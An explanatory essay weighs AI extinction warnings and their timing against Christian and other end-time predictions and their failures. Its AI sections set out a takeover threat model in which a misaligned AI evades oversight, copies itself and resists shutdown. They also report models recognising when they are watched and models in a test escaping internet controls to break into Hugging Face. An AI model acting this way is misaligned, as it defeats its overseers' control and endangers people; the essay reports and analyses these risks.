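# Claims that the end is near in AI extinction warnings

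## What the warnings say is near

Some people who study AI, some who build it and campaigners who want its development to stop have warned that artificial intelligence could end humanity. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the best-known warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field. The statement includes no timeframe, but other warnings do. Hinton, for example, has spoken of a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years.

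An imminence claim is a statement that a decisive or final event is near, with or without a date. Speakers have different events in mind, and much of the argument about whether they are right depends on which one they mean.

### The basic ideas

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across the range of mental work. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a predicted date means little without the definition used. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, defines it in *The Problem* (2024) as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines it slightly more narrowly, as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

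Many who warn of extinction expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. The mathematician I. J. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". MIRI points out that AI is software, so its designers or the AI itself can alter it quickly, and that adding ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting more chips. Not everyone expects an intelligence explosion. The futurist Naam (2026) makes the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* The legal scholar Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the more capable system that resulted, much as humans do.

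A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters often give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The AI Futures Project, which also produced the AI 2027 forecasts, reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its member Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. The milestone arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group has since shortened its forecasts again, but they take the same form. A median of mid 2028 leaves half the probability for later dates, so if 2028 ended without an Automated Coder, Kokotajlo would have reason to revise his forecast, but it would not have failed as a flat prediction of 2028 would.

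The feared route from such systems to extinction begins when companies build AI that is better than people at strategy, science and persuasion. They cannot write its goals into it line by line. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026) argues that developers can only grow and shape these minds and hope the shaping holds. If alignment, the task of getting the goals right, fails, the AI pursues something its makers did not intend. It then has reason to evade oversight, copy itself and resist shutdown, and it may be capable enough to succeed. Deaths could follow from an engineered disease, for example, or from an attack on the infrastructure that keeps people alive. (People could also use AI to build such weapons on purpose, even if the AI does not resist control.) Even MIRI's very pessimistic forecast is conditional. MIRI expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence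 with something like present methods, but it also holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent it.

### Three claims that travel together

Warnings that the end is near tend to mix three claims. The first is that AI with some stated ability will exist soon. The second is that this century matters more than any other, an idea philosophers discuss as the "hinge of history". The third is that the chance to change the outcome is running out.

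Each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a company builds AGI in 2028 and the technology, like electricity, is enormously useful but spreads slowly and stays open to correction for generations. The arrival claim was right, but no chance ran out, and some later century may well matter more. Or suppose nobody builds AGI until 2090, and its design then settles for good who holds power. This century was the decisive one, but people who said in 2026 that AI was close, or that time was short, were mistaken.

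The closing claim is harder to imagine on its own, but one warning nearly makes it alone. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models have become so good at recognising when people are watching them that tests will soon show almost nothing about how they would behave unwatched. The researcher sets no date for superintelligence, and thinks current algorithms are still far inferior to humans in important ways: they need vast amounts of data to become competent, and they learn only superficially once in use. If testers lost the ability to predict unwatched behaviour by 2028, but AI did not overtake people until 2150, a real opportunity would have been lost long before the AI it concerned was built. The people who built that AI in the 2100s would still have more say in the outcome than anyone alive now.

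The claims are only partly independent. If the very last chance to affect the long-run future is running out, then nobody born later can matter as much as people do now, and half of the century claim follows. The other half, the comparison with earlier centuries, would still need its own argument.

Most warnings rely on recursive self-improvement to argue that the chance to respond will end soon after capable AI arrives. If an AI that can do AI research leads to superintelligence within months, then even a fairly modest system arriving soon leaves little time. A reader persuaded by Naam or Salib can accept short timelines and still expect to have years to respond. The speed of the process also matters regardless of when it starts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends raising awareness of an intelligence explosion and studying it in advance, so that people need less time to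 get up to speed when the crucial decisions come. That advice would be sound even for a fast explosion in 2060.

### The events a timeline can refer to

Even the arrival claim includes several different claims. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post in his AI newsletter, lists six events that people mean when they talk about timelines. The ways to tell whether each event has happened differ a good deal.

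| Time until | How anyone could tell |
|---|---|
| An AI system with particular capabilities exists | Tests of the system, if the forecaster defined the capability in advance and the developer discloses the results |
| AI has some impact in the physical world | Ordinary observation, though "some impact" needs a threshold |
| The point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events | Possibly nothing at the time |
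| AI has taken over AI research and development, with humans functionally out of the loop | Records inside the companies |
| AI has visibly taken over | Plain to everyone |
| Every human is dead | Nobody remains to check |

The capability row alone covers several forecasts. The AI Futures Project tracks a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research while remaining narrow in other respects, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz expects the first to lead quickly to the second through recursive self-improvement. He does not present the six events as a sequence with fixed gaps, and he concedes that some are not really moments, since self-improvement will have no exact start time and people will probably gradually lose the ability to change course. Death is already a distinct moment, but for the other events he still finds it useful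 to speak of a point at which each has clearly happened.

Mowshowitz's forecasts for 2027 depend on the event, a difference that is lost if a reader remembers only that he "says 2027". He puts the chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives that year at under 50%, though not far under. He considers passing the point of no return that year a realistic possibility, but unlikely. He also concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than this, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

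Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, similarly distinguishes takeover from death. In a post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he wrote that he expects humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers build it without more robust alignment, and that if this happens, "most people could die". He expects the loss of control but calls the deaths only possible, and he says "most people" rather than everyone. By November, according to Mowshowitz, Christiano saw a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, which is a forecast of takeover rather than extinction.

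The shorthand "p(doom)", for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, obscures these differences. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people use it to mean literal extinction, and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The figure often comes without a time period, too. Such figures can't be ranked by size alone. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a survey in which 272 experts saw a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. That probability is higher and the period shorter than in many extinction estimates, but the event is far smaller.

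### One warning taken apart

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, replied on X to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned with a public warning. Hubinger agreed with Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the post in full.

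Hubinger put the chance of AI killing every human by September 2036 at more than 10%, with no upper limit. The event, period and probability all became less precise as the statement spread. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than" and added the condition "without proper safeguards". Coxon's own warning had a nearer limit, the end of the decade, but included no probability. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen in the next few years, which widens the event and shortens the period. Months earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had spoken of a "non-zero chance" of AI killing everyone on the planet, NDTV reported, without giving a time limit.

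Hubinger called the risk from present systems low, according to Sky News' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*. He was worried about AI building smarter versions of itself, which he said "is happening faster than we thought". Axios wrote that nobody was warning of an "imminent high-level threat". That is fair as a description of the models of September 2026, but it understates the claim that everyone alive has a more than one-in-ten chance of being killed by AI within ten years.

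Humanity's survival to September 2036 would not by itself show that Hubinger was wrong, since a risk just above 10% still leaves a nearly 90% chance of survival. Suppose a reader in 2026 finds a 10% forecast and a 0.1% forecast equally credible. Survival has a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.999 under the second, so a reader who survives should give the 10% forecast a credence of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%, down three percentage points. If the first forecast were 90% instead, its credence would drop from 50% to about 9%. Survival would therefore count against the high values that ">10%" permits, but hardly at all against the low ones.

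Better evidence comes from the steps on the way. On the route Hubinger fears, three things must happen by 2036, and the chance of extinction is the product of their probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(loss of control, given superintelligence) × P(everyone dies, given loss of control)

His post has no such breakdown, but the arithmetic still applies. No factor can exceed 1, so the product can exceed 10% only if every factor does. If the three were equal, each would have to be above 46%. Showing that any one of them is below 10% would refute the figure, at least for this route, without waiting for 2036.

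A reply in the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists three indicators of how soon superintelligence might arrive: the length of tasks AI can complete, which the evaluation group METR tracks, studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue from AI coding. Faster-than-exponential growth in the METR trend would point to an earlier arrival, and a long stall would point to a later one. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport disputes the estimate's assumption about when superintelligence will arrive. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are more uneven and limited than the companies' announcements suggest. If he is right, the estimate depends on some other kind of AI arriving by 2036.

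Loss of control is harder to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) describes two readings of this and similar break-ins. To Coxon and Hubinger, they look like early signs of a catastrophe. Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher, regards them as security incidents, for which better security practice may be the more attainable remedy. Both readings fit the facts. The break-ins show that models can get past their developers' controls, but not that a later failure would be irreparable. If the OpenAI researcher is right about testing, a model may behave well in a test because it knows it is being observed, so good behaviour would be weak evidence of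 safety, though bad behaviour would still count against the model.

There are no past cases to show whether everyone would die after a loss of control, so estimates rest mostly on judgement. The engineer Gold (2026) objects to Hubinger's number for this reason in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. He writes that epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic had populations to study and earlier outbreaks to compare, whereas nobody has observed an extinction by AI, and that a percentage from a company's head of alignment science sounds like an expert measurement. Hinton, who gives such estimates himself, has called them wild guesses. Gold is right that Hubinger's number is one well-placed person's degree of belief. But the same objection applies to a confident 0.1%, so it leaves the size of the risk open.

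## How religious movements have announced a near end

People can believe that the end is near without having a date in mind. In a Pew Research Center survey of Americans in December 2022, 39% said they believed they were living in the end times, but only 10% said that Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime, according to The Conversation. At least 29% therefore believed they were living in the end times but did not say that Jesus was likely to return while they were alive. Other believers have named a year, a day or even an hour. Christian history has many examples of both kinds of belief, and the undated kind came first.

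### The New Testament

In Mark's Gospel, which most scholars date to around 70 CE, Jesus tells a crowd that some of them "will not taste death" before they see the kingdom of God come with power (9:1). Later he describes wars, persecution, a darkened sun and the Son of Man arriving in clouds, and says that "this generation will not pass away" until all of it has happened (13:30). He then adds that nobody knows the day or the hour, not even the Son (13:32). The sayings set an outer limit of roughly one lifetime and rule out a more exact date.

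Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, from about 50 CE, is probably the oldest surviving Christian text. Some members of the church in Thessalonica had died, and the others feared that the dead would miss Christ's return. Paul assures them in chapter 4 that the dead will rise first, and that "we who are alive" will then join them in the clouds. The "we" suggests that Paul thought he might well still be alive when Christ returned.

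The New Testament letter 2 Peter, which many scholars date to the early second century, responds to outsiders who asked why Christ's promised return had not happened, since the first generation had died and the world went on as before. The letter replies that for God one day is like a thousand years and a thousand years like one day (3:8), and that the apparent slowness is patience, which gives more people time to repent. If this is accepted, no amount of waiting can count against the promise. The letter still treats the end as urgent, warning that the day will come like a thief and telling believers they can hasten it by how they live.

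Scholars have argued for over a century about whether Jesus expected the end within a generation. Johannes Weiss in 1892 and Albert Schweitzer in 1906 concluded that he did, and that he was wrong. E. P. Sanders, Dale Allison and Bart Ehrman have since defended versions of this view. Their strongest argument is that the people closest to Jesus before and after him expected the end. John the Baptist, who baptised him, preached an approaching judgement, and after Jesus' death, Paul and the first churches expected one soon. It would be odd if Jesus had not expected one too. They also argue that Christians are unlikely to have invented a prediction that embarrassed them.

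Their opponents disagree among themselves. C. H. Dodd thought Jesus announced a kingdom already present in his own work. John Dominic Crossan and Marcus Borg attribute the sayings about a near end largely to the early church, and Crossan holds that Jesus broke with John the Baptist's message. N. T. Wright accepts that Jesus said something like Mark 13:30 but reads the falling stars as standard prophetic imagery for a political disaster. On that reading, the prediction came true in 70 CE, when Roman troops destroyed Jerusalem and its temple, about forty years after Jesus spoke.

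The argument from embarrassment is weaker than it seems, because some of Jesus' generation were still alive around 70 CE and the saying had not yet been proved wrong. The argument from John and Paul is harder to rebut. Even if Jesus did not believe the end was near, his followers did within about twenty years of his death, and their movement survived when the end did not come. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, a study of how religious groups cope with missed dates, counts early Christianity among the groups that survived by gradually reinterpreting what they had expected.

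### William Miller, 1843 to 1844

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist lay preacher in New York State, believed the Bible contained the date of Christ's return in code. Daniel 8:14 says that a sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller took each day to mean a year, and the cleansing to mean Christ's return to purify the earth. He counted 2,300 years from 457 BC, when, by his reckoning, a Persian king ordered the restoration of Jerusalem, and arrived at 1843.

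William Miller began teaching publicly in 1831 and for years said only that Christ would return "about" 1843. When newspapers wrongly reported that he had named April 23, he replied by publishing a window, from March 21, 1843 to March 21, 1844. *Sketches of the Christian Life and Public Labors of William Miller* reprints his recollection that some followers had fixed on particular days but that he "could see no evidence for such". He had little doubt about the window itself, and Christianity Today quotes him in early 1844, with under three months left: "Never has my faith been stronger than at this very moment."

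Miller's window for Christ's return closed, and many followers left. He admitted his error about a month later, though he still thought the return was near. The famous date came from Samuel Snow, a sceptic turned Millerite preacher. Snow pointed out that there was no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1, so 2,300 full years from 457 BC end in 1844. He also moved the start of the count from spring to autumn. Since the high priest of ancient Israel cleansed the sanctuary on the Day of Atonement, Snow expected Christ on that day, which he put at October 22, 1844. According to American Heritage's *When Hereafter Was Now*, zealous followers had been pressing Miller for a more exact date, and he finally endorsed Snow's, or at least did not challenge it. By October 11, Miller was writing that he had never seen such faith among his people.

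*The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4*, by LeRoy Froom, describes the last week before the Millerites expected the world to end. Merchants shut their shops, farmers left potatoes in the ground and apples on the trees, and teachers and magistrates resigned. Some people gave away their goods. These details need some caution because much of the reporting at the time came from a press that despised the Millerites, and according to American Heritage, it is hard to know what really happened in their ranks. But Froom was an Adventist historian and had no obvious reason to make his tradition's founders look reckless.

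Adventists call the failure of Miller's prediction the Great Disappointment. The name fits because the Millerites longed for the end, which to them meant rescue. The Conversation points out that people who use "apocalypse" in a secular sense rarely mean anything so hopeful. An estimated 50,000 people had accepted Miller's message, and they responded to the failure in different ways. *William Miller's Apology and Defence*, published in 1845, opens with the principle that "the public has a right to expect" a candid statement from a man whose prediction has failed. Miller wrote that he "had confidently believed" in the Advent. Others calculated new dates, and one group settled on 1854. As each new date passed, fewer people were willing to accept the next. Many still believed that Christ would return soon but stopped naming dates.

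The most durable explanation for the failed prediction came from Hiram Edson, who had waited with other Adventists in a barn in Port Gibson, New York, until midnight on October 22. After praying with those who stayed past dawn, he set out to encourage other believers. On the way, Melton recounts, it came to him that Christ had entered the inner room of the heavenly sanctuary for the first time on October 22, to do work that had to come before his return. Edson thus kept Miller's date but changed the event. People who agreed with him founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which today has millions of members. Melton calls this kind of reinterpretation spiritualization. Believers come to see a public event that failed to occur as an invisible one that did, and because nobody can check the new claim, it can't be disproved as the original was.

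### The Watch Tower Society and 1975

The Watch Tower Society, the organisation behind Jehovah's Witnesses, had already been wrong about several dates when it raised expectations for 1975. Its founder, Charles Taze Russell, had expected God's kingdom to replace human governments in 1914. The Society later taught that Christ had begun to rule invisibly in heaven that year. Russell's successor, Joseph Rutherford, expected Abraham and other patriarchs to return to life in 1925.

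In a 1966 book, the Watch Tower Society calculated that six thousand years of human history would end in the autumn of 1975, counting from the creation of Adam in the autumn of 4026 BC. The Society compared those years to six working days of a thousand years each, with Christ's thousand-year reign as the sabbath. It reasoned that it would be fitting for the reign to begin when the six thousand years ended.

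Officially, the Jehovah's Witnesses only strongly suggested that the end would come in 1975. In 1968 *The Watchtower* said it was possible that the battle of Armageddon would be over by the autumn of 1975. It did not commit to the date because the sabbath might count from the creation of Eve, and the Bible does not say how long after Adam she was created. But it added that the difference might be weeks or months, not years. Some Witnesses took the suggestion as a firm date and sold their homes to spend the remaining time preaching. In 1974 the Watch Tower Society's newsletter for its congregations praised them for it.

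The end did not come in 1975. The following year *The Watchtower* told disappointed readers to adjust their viewpoint, since God's word had not failed them. The number of active Witnesses fell slightly in 1977 and again in 1978 before growth resumed. In 1980 the magazine conceded that its own publications had helped build up the hope. Because of the hedge about Eve, the leadership could accurately say that it had promised nothing, and so could leave most of the blame with members who had sold their houses. Miller, who had been much more definite, took the blame himself.

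The Society also set a limit without a specific date, based on the same saying that troubles scholars of Mark. For decades it taught that the generation alive in 1914 would live to see the end. In 1995, with few of those people left, it dropped that reading, and it now teaches that the "generation" includes later believers whose lives overlapped with theirs. In *How Prophecy Succeeds*, Chryssides (2010) traces the Society's changing calculations through four periods and argues that neither the Society nor biblical scholars see prophecy as a prediction that can fail. That is a fair account of how the Society sees itself, but a member who sold a house in 1974 had acted on a prediction in the ordinary sense.

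### Harold Camping and 2011

Harold Camping, who ran the California-based Christian network Family Radio, suggested in the early 1990s that Christ would return in September 1994. In a 2005 book, he named May 21, 2011 as Judgement Day, when God would take the saved up to heaven, and October 21 of that year as the end of the world.

Harold Camping predicted that the end would come in 2011. He dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC, and in Genesis, God gives Noah seven days' warning. The line in 2 Peter that a day is like a thousand years was written to explain why the end had not yet come. Camping used it as a conversion rate, so that the seven days also stood for 7,000 years. Because there is no year zero, 7,000 years after 4990 BC is 2011.

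Camping made a second calculation that seemed to confirm the date. He placed the crucifixion on April 1, 33 CE and counted 722,500 days from then to May 21, 2011. That number is the square of 5 × 10 × 17, and in his scheme 5 stood for atonement, 10 for completeness and 17 for heaven. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Camping chose the meanings of the numbers, the starting event and the operation. With that much freedom, a patient person can find a striking pattern for many dates.

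He called the date certain "beyond the shadow of a doubt" and said the event would arrive at 6 p.m. in each time zone in turn. Family Radio paid for billboards in many countries. Some followers left their jobs to travel in caravans and warn people, and one retired transit worker spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements in New York. The followers believed him. When economists offered them money payable after the date, nearly all preferred a far smaller sum at once.

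On May 23, 2011, Camping said that judgement had come on May 21 as he had predicted, but spiritually, and that the physical end would still follow in October. He had a stroke in June, and the world did not end in October. In March 2012 he wrote to his listeners that he had been wrong and that trying to set a date was sinful. He quoted the verse that nobody knows the day or the hour, which critics had been quoting to him for years. Family Radio lost donors and sold many of its stations.

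### What happens when prophecy fails

The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter thought that under some conditions a belief would grow stronger after disconfirmation, the passing of a predicted date without the predicted event. A committed believer whose prophecy has failed holds two thoughts that clash, an uncomfortable state that Festinger named cognitive dissonance. Giving up the belief would remove the discomfort, but that is too hard for someone who has already lost a job or a reputation over it. Winning converts eases the discomfort because a belief seems truer when more people share it.

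The psychologists set five conditions. The believer must hold the belief with conviction and act on it, must have made commitments that are hard to undo, and must have the support of fellow believers. The prediction must be specific enough to fail, and it must fail beyond dispute. In 1954 they found a group that seemed to qualify. Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife, believed that beings from space sent her messages through her handwriting. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on December 21, and flying saucers would collect her followers beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers.

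*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) describes how members removed the metal from their clothes and waited through the night for a flying saucer. Towards morning, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had turned most reporters away now telephoned the newspapers themselves. The three psychologists observing the group took this as the surge in proselytising they had predicted, and suggested that early Christianity might have spread for a similar reason after the crucifixion.

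Other researchers looked for the surge in recruiting and did not find it. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied a Pentecostal group that expected a nuclear attack in the early 1960s. About 135 people went into shelters, and 103 of them stayed underground for 42 days. They came out saying that God had tested their faith, but they made no effort to recruit, although reporters were waiting for them.

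Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When The Bombs Drop*, report an even closer test. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, led a small sect that had split from the Baha'i faith. He predicted that nuclear war would begin on April 29, 1980, at 5:55 p.m. local time. The sect met all five conditions. Jensen had written that a religion unable to name the day and hour "lacks Divine Guidance", and his followers had run up debts building shelters. Jensen let the researchers attend, and some were in the shelters at the predicted time.

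At 5:55 nobody said anything. Around 8:30 a group went to a restaurant, where they ate mostly in silence and no one mentioned the bombs. Jensen moved the date to May 7 and then to May 22 or 23, and later admitted that by then he was "grasping at straws". He told his followers to teach as never before and brought a box of books for them to hand out, but nobody took one. About 80 people had come to the feast on the night before the predicted war. Attendance fell to 36 on May 16 and to 11 by late September.

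Poor attendance did not always mean lost faith. Six months later Balch and colleagues could find only four defectors in Missoula, but almost all the believers in other states had given up. The Missoula members talked less about war and more about living by Baha'i principles. Teaching had slowly resumed by 1982. Between 1980 and 1995 Jensen set twenty dates for Armageddon or for smaller disasters leading up to it.

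Archival evidence has undermined the original study more than its critics expected. After an archive opened a sealed box of Festinger's papers, Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the researchers' notes with their book and found that Martin's group had been recruiting all along. In the spring of 1954, Martin was already receiving messages to "spread the news". Charles Laughead, a physician and her most active follower, sent an announcement to editors in August. *When Prophecy Fails* states that no recipient printed it, but a UFO magazine did so in September. The book also treats similar behaviour differently depending on the date. It places the hour-plus that Martin spent explaining her prophecy to a cemetery-plot salesman in early December in a period of little recruiting, but uses the hour and a half she spent with an Air Force sergeant on December 18 to illustrate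 the surge in recruiting.

The researchers also influenced the events they came to observe. The group held Riecken, whom Martin called "Brother Henry", in high spiritual regard. On the crucial night he mocked her first attempt to explain and walked out. Laughead followed him and spoke passionately about faith. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after Riecken had returned and announced that his doubts were gone. One paid observer had invented a dream of being rescued from a flood, which Martin took as independent confirmation of her prophecy.

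Some of Kelly's evidence is less clear-cut. Several of the liveliest recruiting scenes date from December 18 and 19, after the saucers had failed to arrive once, so a defender of Festinger could count them as reactions to failure. This objection does not apply to the messages from the spring or the August announcement. Kelly also writes that Martin recanted, but she told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a physical pick-up, and Laughead suggested that their spirits might have been lifted. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* rightly calls this more nuanced than an admission of error. It is closer to what Edson did in 1844, though this time it did not hold a group together. The members dispersed within weeks, and Martin's later teachings, which fill 24 volumes, neither defend nor describe the prophecy.

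The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their UFO beliefs after the failure. He also doubts that flaws in this study seriously weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance. *Prophecy and Dissonance*, a 2009 reassessment, had already objected in its opening that scholars judge Festinger by proselytising alone. Both points are reasonable, but proselytising was the surprising part of the theory, since few doubted that some people keep a belief after bad news.

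The claim that failed prophecy makes believers recruit harder has lost its only strong case. Kelly cites studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, including one of Dutch members after 1975, that found less proselytising after a failure. The reinterpretation of failed dates is well documented, from the Millerites to Camping, but scholars disagree about how often it saves a group. Melton wrote that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups. In a companion paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly replies that groups that fall apart leave little for scholars to study, so survivors are over-represented. Even among the published cases, he finds that the most common outcome is the end of the group.

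Kelly also finds that groups do better when their prophecy rests on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible than when it rests on a leader's private revelation. The cases here fit that finding, since Millerites who gave up Miller's conclusion still had the Bible and could keep looking for his mistake, while Martin's followers had only her word. Balch and colleagues proposed another explanation, that a group recovers if its members face the failure together and the leader explains it at once, which Jensen did not do. But one of their two examples of recovery was Martin's group, which, if Kelly is right, never recovered.

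### Who sets the date, and what counts as failure

The cases differ in four features of timing, which do not always go together.

| Case | Who set the time | Method | How it moved | What happened to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sayings in Mark | Jesus or the early church | Prophetic authority | From a lifetime to no limit | 2 Peter removed it |
| Miller's movement | Miller set the year, Snow the day | Counting from Daniel | By seven months, then to other years or no date | Miller conceded; Edson changed the event |
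| Watch Tower Society | The leadership | Counting from Adam | To no fixed date | A hedge had blurred it beforehand |
| Camping | Camping alone | Counting from the flood | By five months | He changed the event, then conceded |
| Martin | Martin | Messages from space | By hours, then cancelled | She declared the danger over |

The demand for an exact date sometimes came from people other than the leader. Miller resisted naming a day, but his followers demanded one and the press invented one for him. A calculation is also not necessarily more open to correction than a revelation. Snow found a real mistake in Miller's arithmetic, which had counted a year zero that does not exist, but correcting it only produced a more exact wrong date. Checking the arithmetic could not reveal the underlying error, which was the assumption that Daniel's days predicted anything about the nineteenth century.

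Of the four, what counts as failure is the hardest to pin down. *The Truth of Messages from Beyond* (2026), an article on ancient oracles and modern prophecy, argues that events can disprove an expectation based on one interpretation of a prophecy, but never the prophecy itself. This is logically correct, and it explains why Edson could keep the date. But it also means that a prophecy without an agreed interpretation predicts nothing. Jensen's followers could have held him to 5:55 p.m. because he had told them beforehand what would happen then. Moving the date to May 7 kept that test in place, but his later claim that worldwide press coverage had fulfilled the prophecy removed it.

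If the group's goodness averted the flood, as Martin claimed, then the dry morning of December 21 confirmed her message. Any warning of a preventable disaster, even a sound one, has this difficulty, because a success and a false alarm look the same. Telling them apart requires evidence that the danger existed and that the action could have stopped it, and Martin had no evidence of either.

### An end that is always present

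While Kelly and Melton ask what happens to groups, the literary critic Frank Kermode was more interested in what happens to the idea of the end. In *The Sense of an Ending* (1967), he starts from the fact that people live in the middle of things, after the world began and before it ends. They invent a beginning and an end to give their stretch of time a shape. His example is a clock. We say that it goes "tick-tock", although the two sounds are the same, because calling the second one "tock" turns the interval into a little plot with an ending.

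Kermode thought predictions of the end survive so well because they meet this need. Interpreters of Revelation nearly always assume that the end is close, and when it does not come, their successors revise the scheme. Apocalypse, he wrote, "can be disconfirmed without being discredited". Over centuries of revision, the end also changes from imminent, an event just ahead, to immanent, something present in every moment. Kermode saw this change beginning in Paul and John, and traced to it the modern habit of treating one's own time as a crisis or an age of transition, in which each decision might be the decisive one. Many of the Americans who told Pew that they were living in the end times, yet did not expect to see Jesus return, may feel something similar.

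When a sense that the end is near isn't tied to a date, no missed date can disprove it, so it is poor evidence about the world. Kermode recognised this when he called crisis a way of thinking about one's moment rather than a property of the moment. Lecturing in 1965, three years after the Cuban missile crisis, he included his own generation. He thought the fear of nuclear bombs was no more authentic as a feeling than the terror of people who had once seen armies in the sky. He may well have been right about the feeling, but the bombs existed, and anyone who wanted to know how likely they were to fall had to study missiles and governments.

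## How AI warnings state their timing

Five of seven prominent AI warnings published between 2017 and 2026 give no date for the catastrophe they describe. The other two, both from November 2026, give a probability that it will happen within the following twelve months.

### Warnings that give no date

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. The signatories asked them to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, and to spend the pause writing shared safety rules. They said the request was urgent because the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race". They were less specific about when the danger would arrive, asking whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart,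 obsolete and replace us", a question reprinted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*. By the autumn the laboratories had not paused, so the request had failed. No disaster had occurred either, but this did not contradict the letter, which gave no date for one.

Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that gave no time period, not even the letter's six months. It says only that reducing the extinction risk "should be a global priority". The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war fits the lack of a date, since governments prepare for both every year without expecting either in any particular year. The statement probably has no date because hundreds of people with different timelines had to agree on it. Some signatories had their own estimates. MIRI cites two from Hinton, a 10% risk within 20 years and a remark in April 2024 that the risk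 was "more than 50%", with no time period.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2017 that people should not expect to know when AGI is close. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* draws on an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a waiting room. 75% of the students who sat there alone reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful less because it tells people there is a fire than because it lets them leave without looking foolish. He thought AGI would have no such signal, and that many experts would keep saying it was decades away until very near the end. He had once asked a conference panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists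 gave tentative answers, though the panel had sounded much surer that AGI was far off.

Yudkowsky said explicitly that he was not making a forecast: "I don't mean to say we know that AGI is imminent." He meant that nobody knew how many discoveries were still missing, and that they still wouldn't know after the next breakthrough. This is a good argument against confident sceptics, but it applies equally to people who feel sure that the end is close, since they have no grounds for saying it is two years away rather than twenty.

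By 2022 his tone had changed completely. On April 1 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fool's Day joke and quotes its opening, which declares it "obvious at this point" that humanity will not solve alignment "or even try very hard". Yudkowsky proposed to measure dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If *p* is the chance that humanity survives, its score in bits is:

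log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Under the formula in Yudkowsky's post, raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 adds about one bit. The formula does not include time. The post is almost purely a closing claim, since Yudkowsky holds that the chance to prevent the outcome is almost gone but gives no date for the outcome. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all a joke. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, then adds that it previews what he might need to say later. This makes it hard to hold him to the claim, although the post's pessimism matches what he has written seriously elsewhere.

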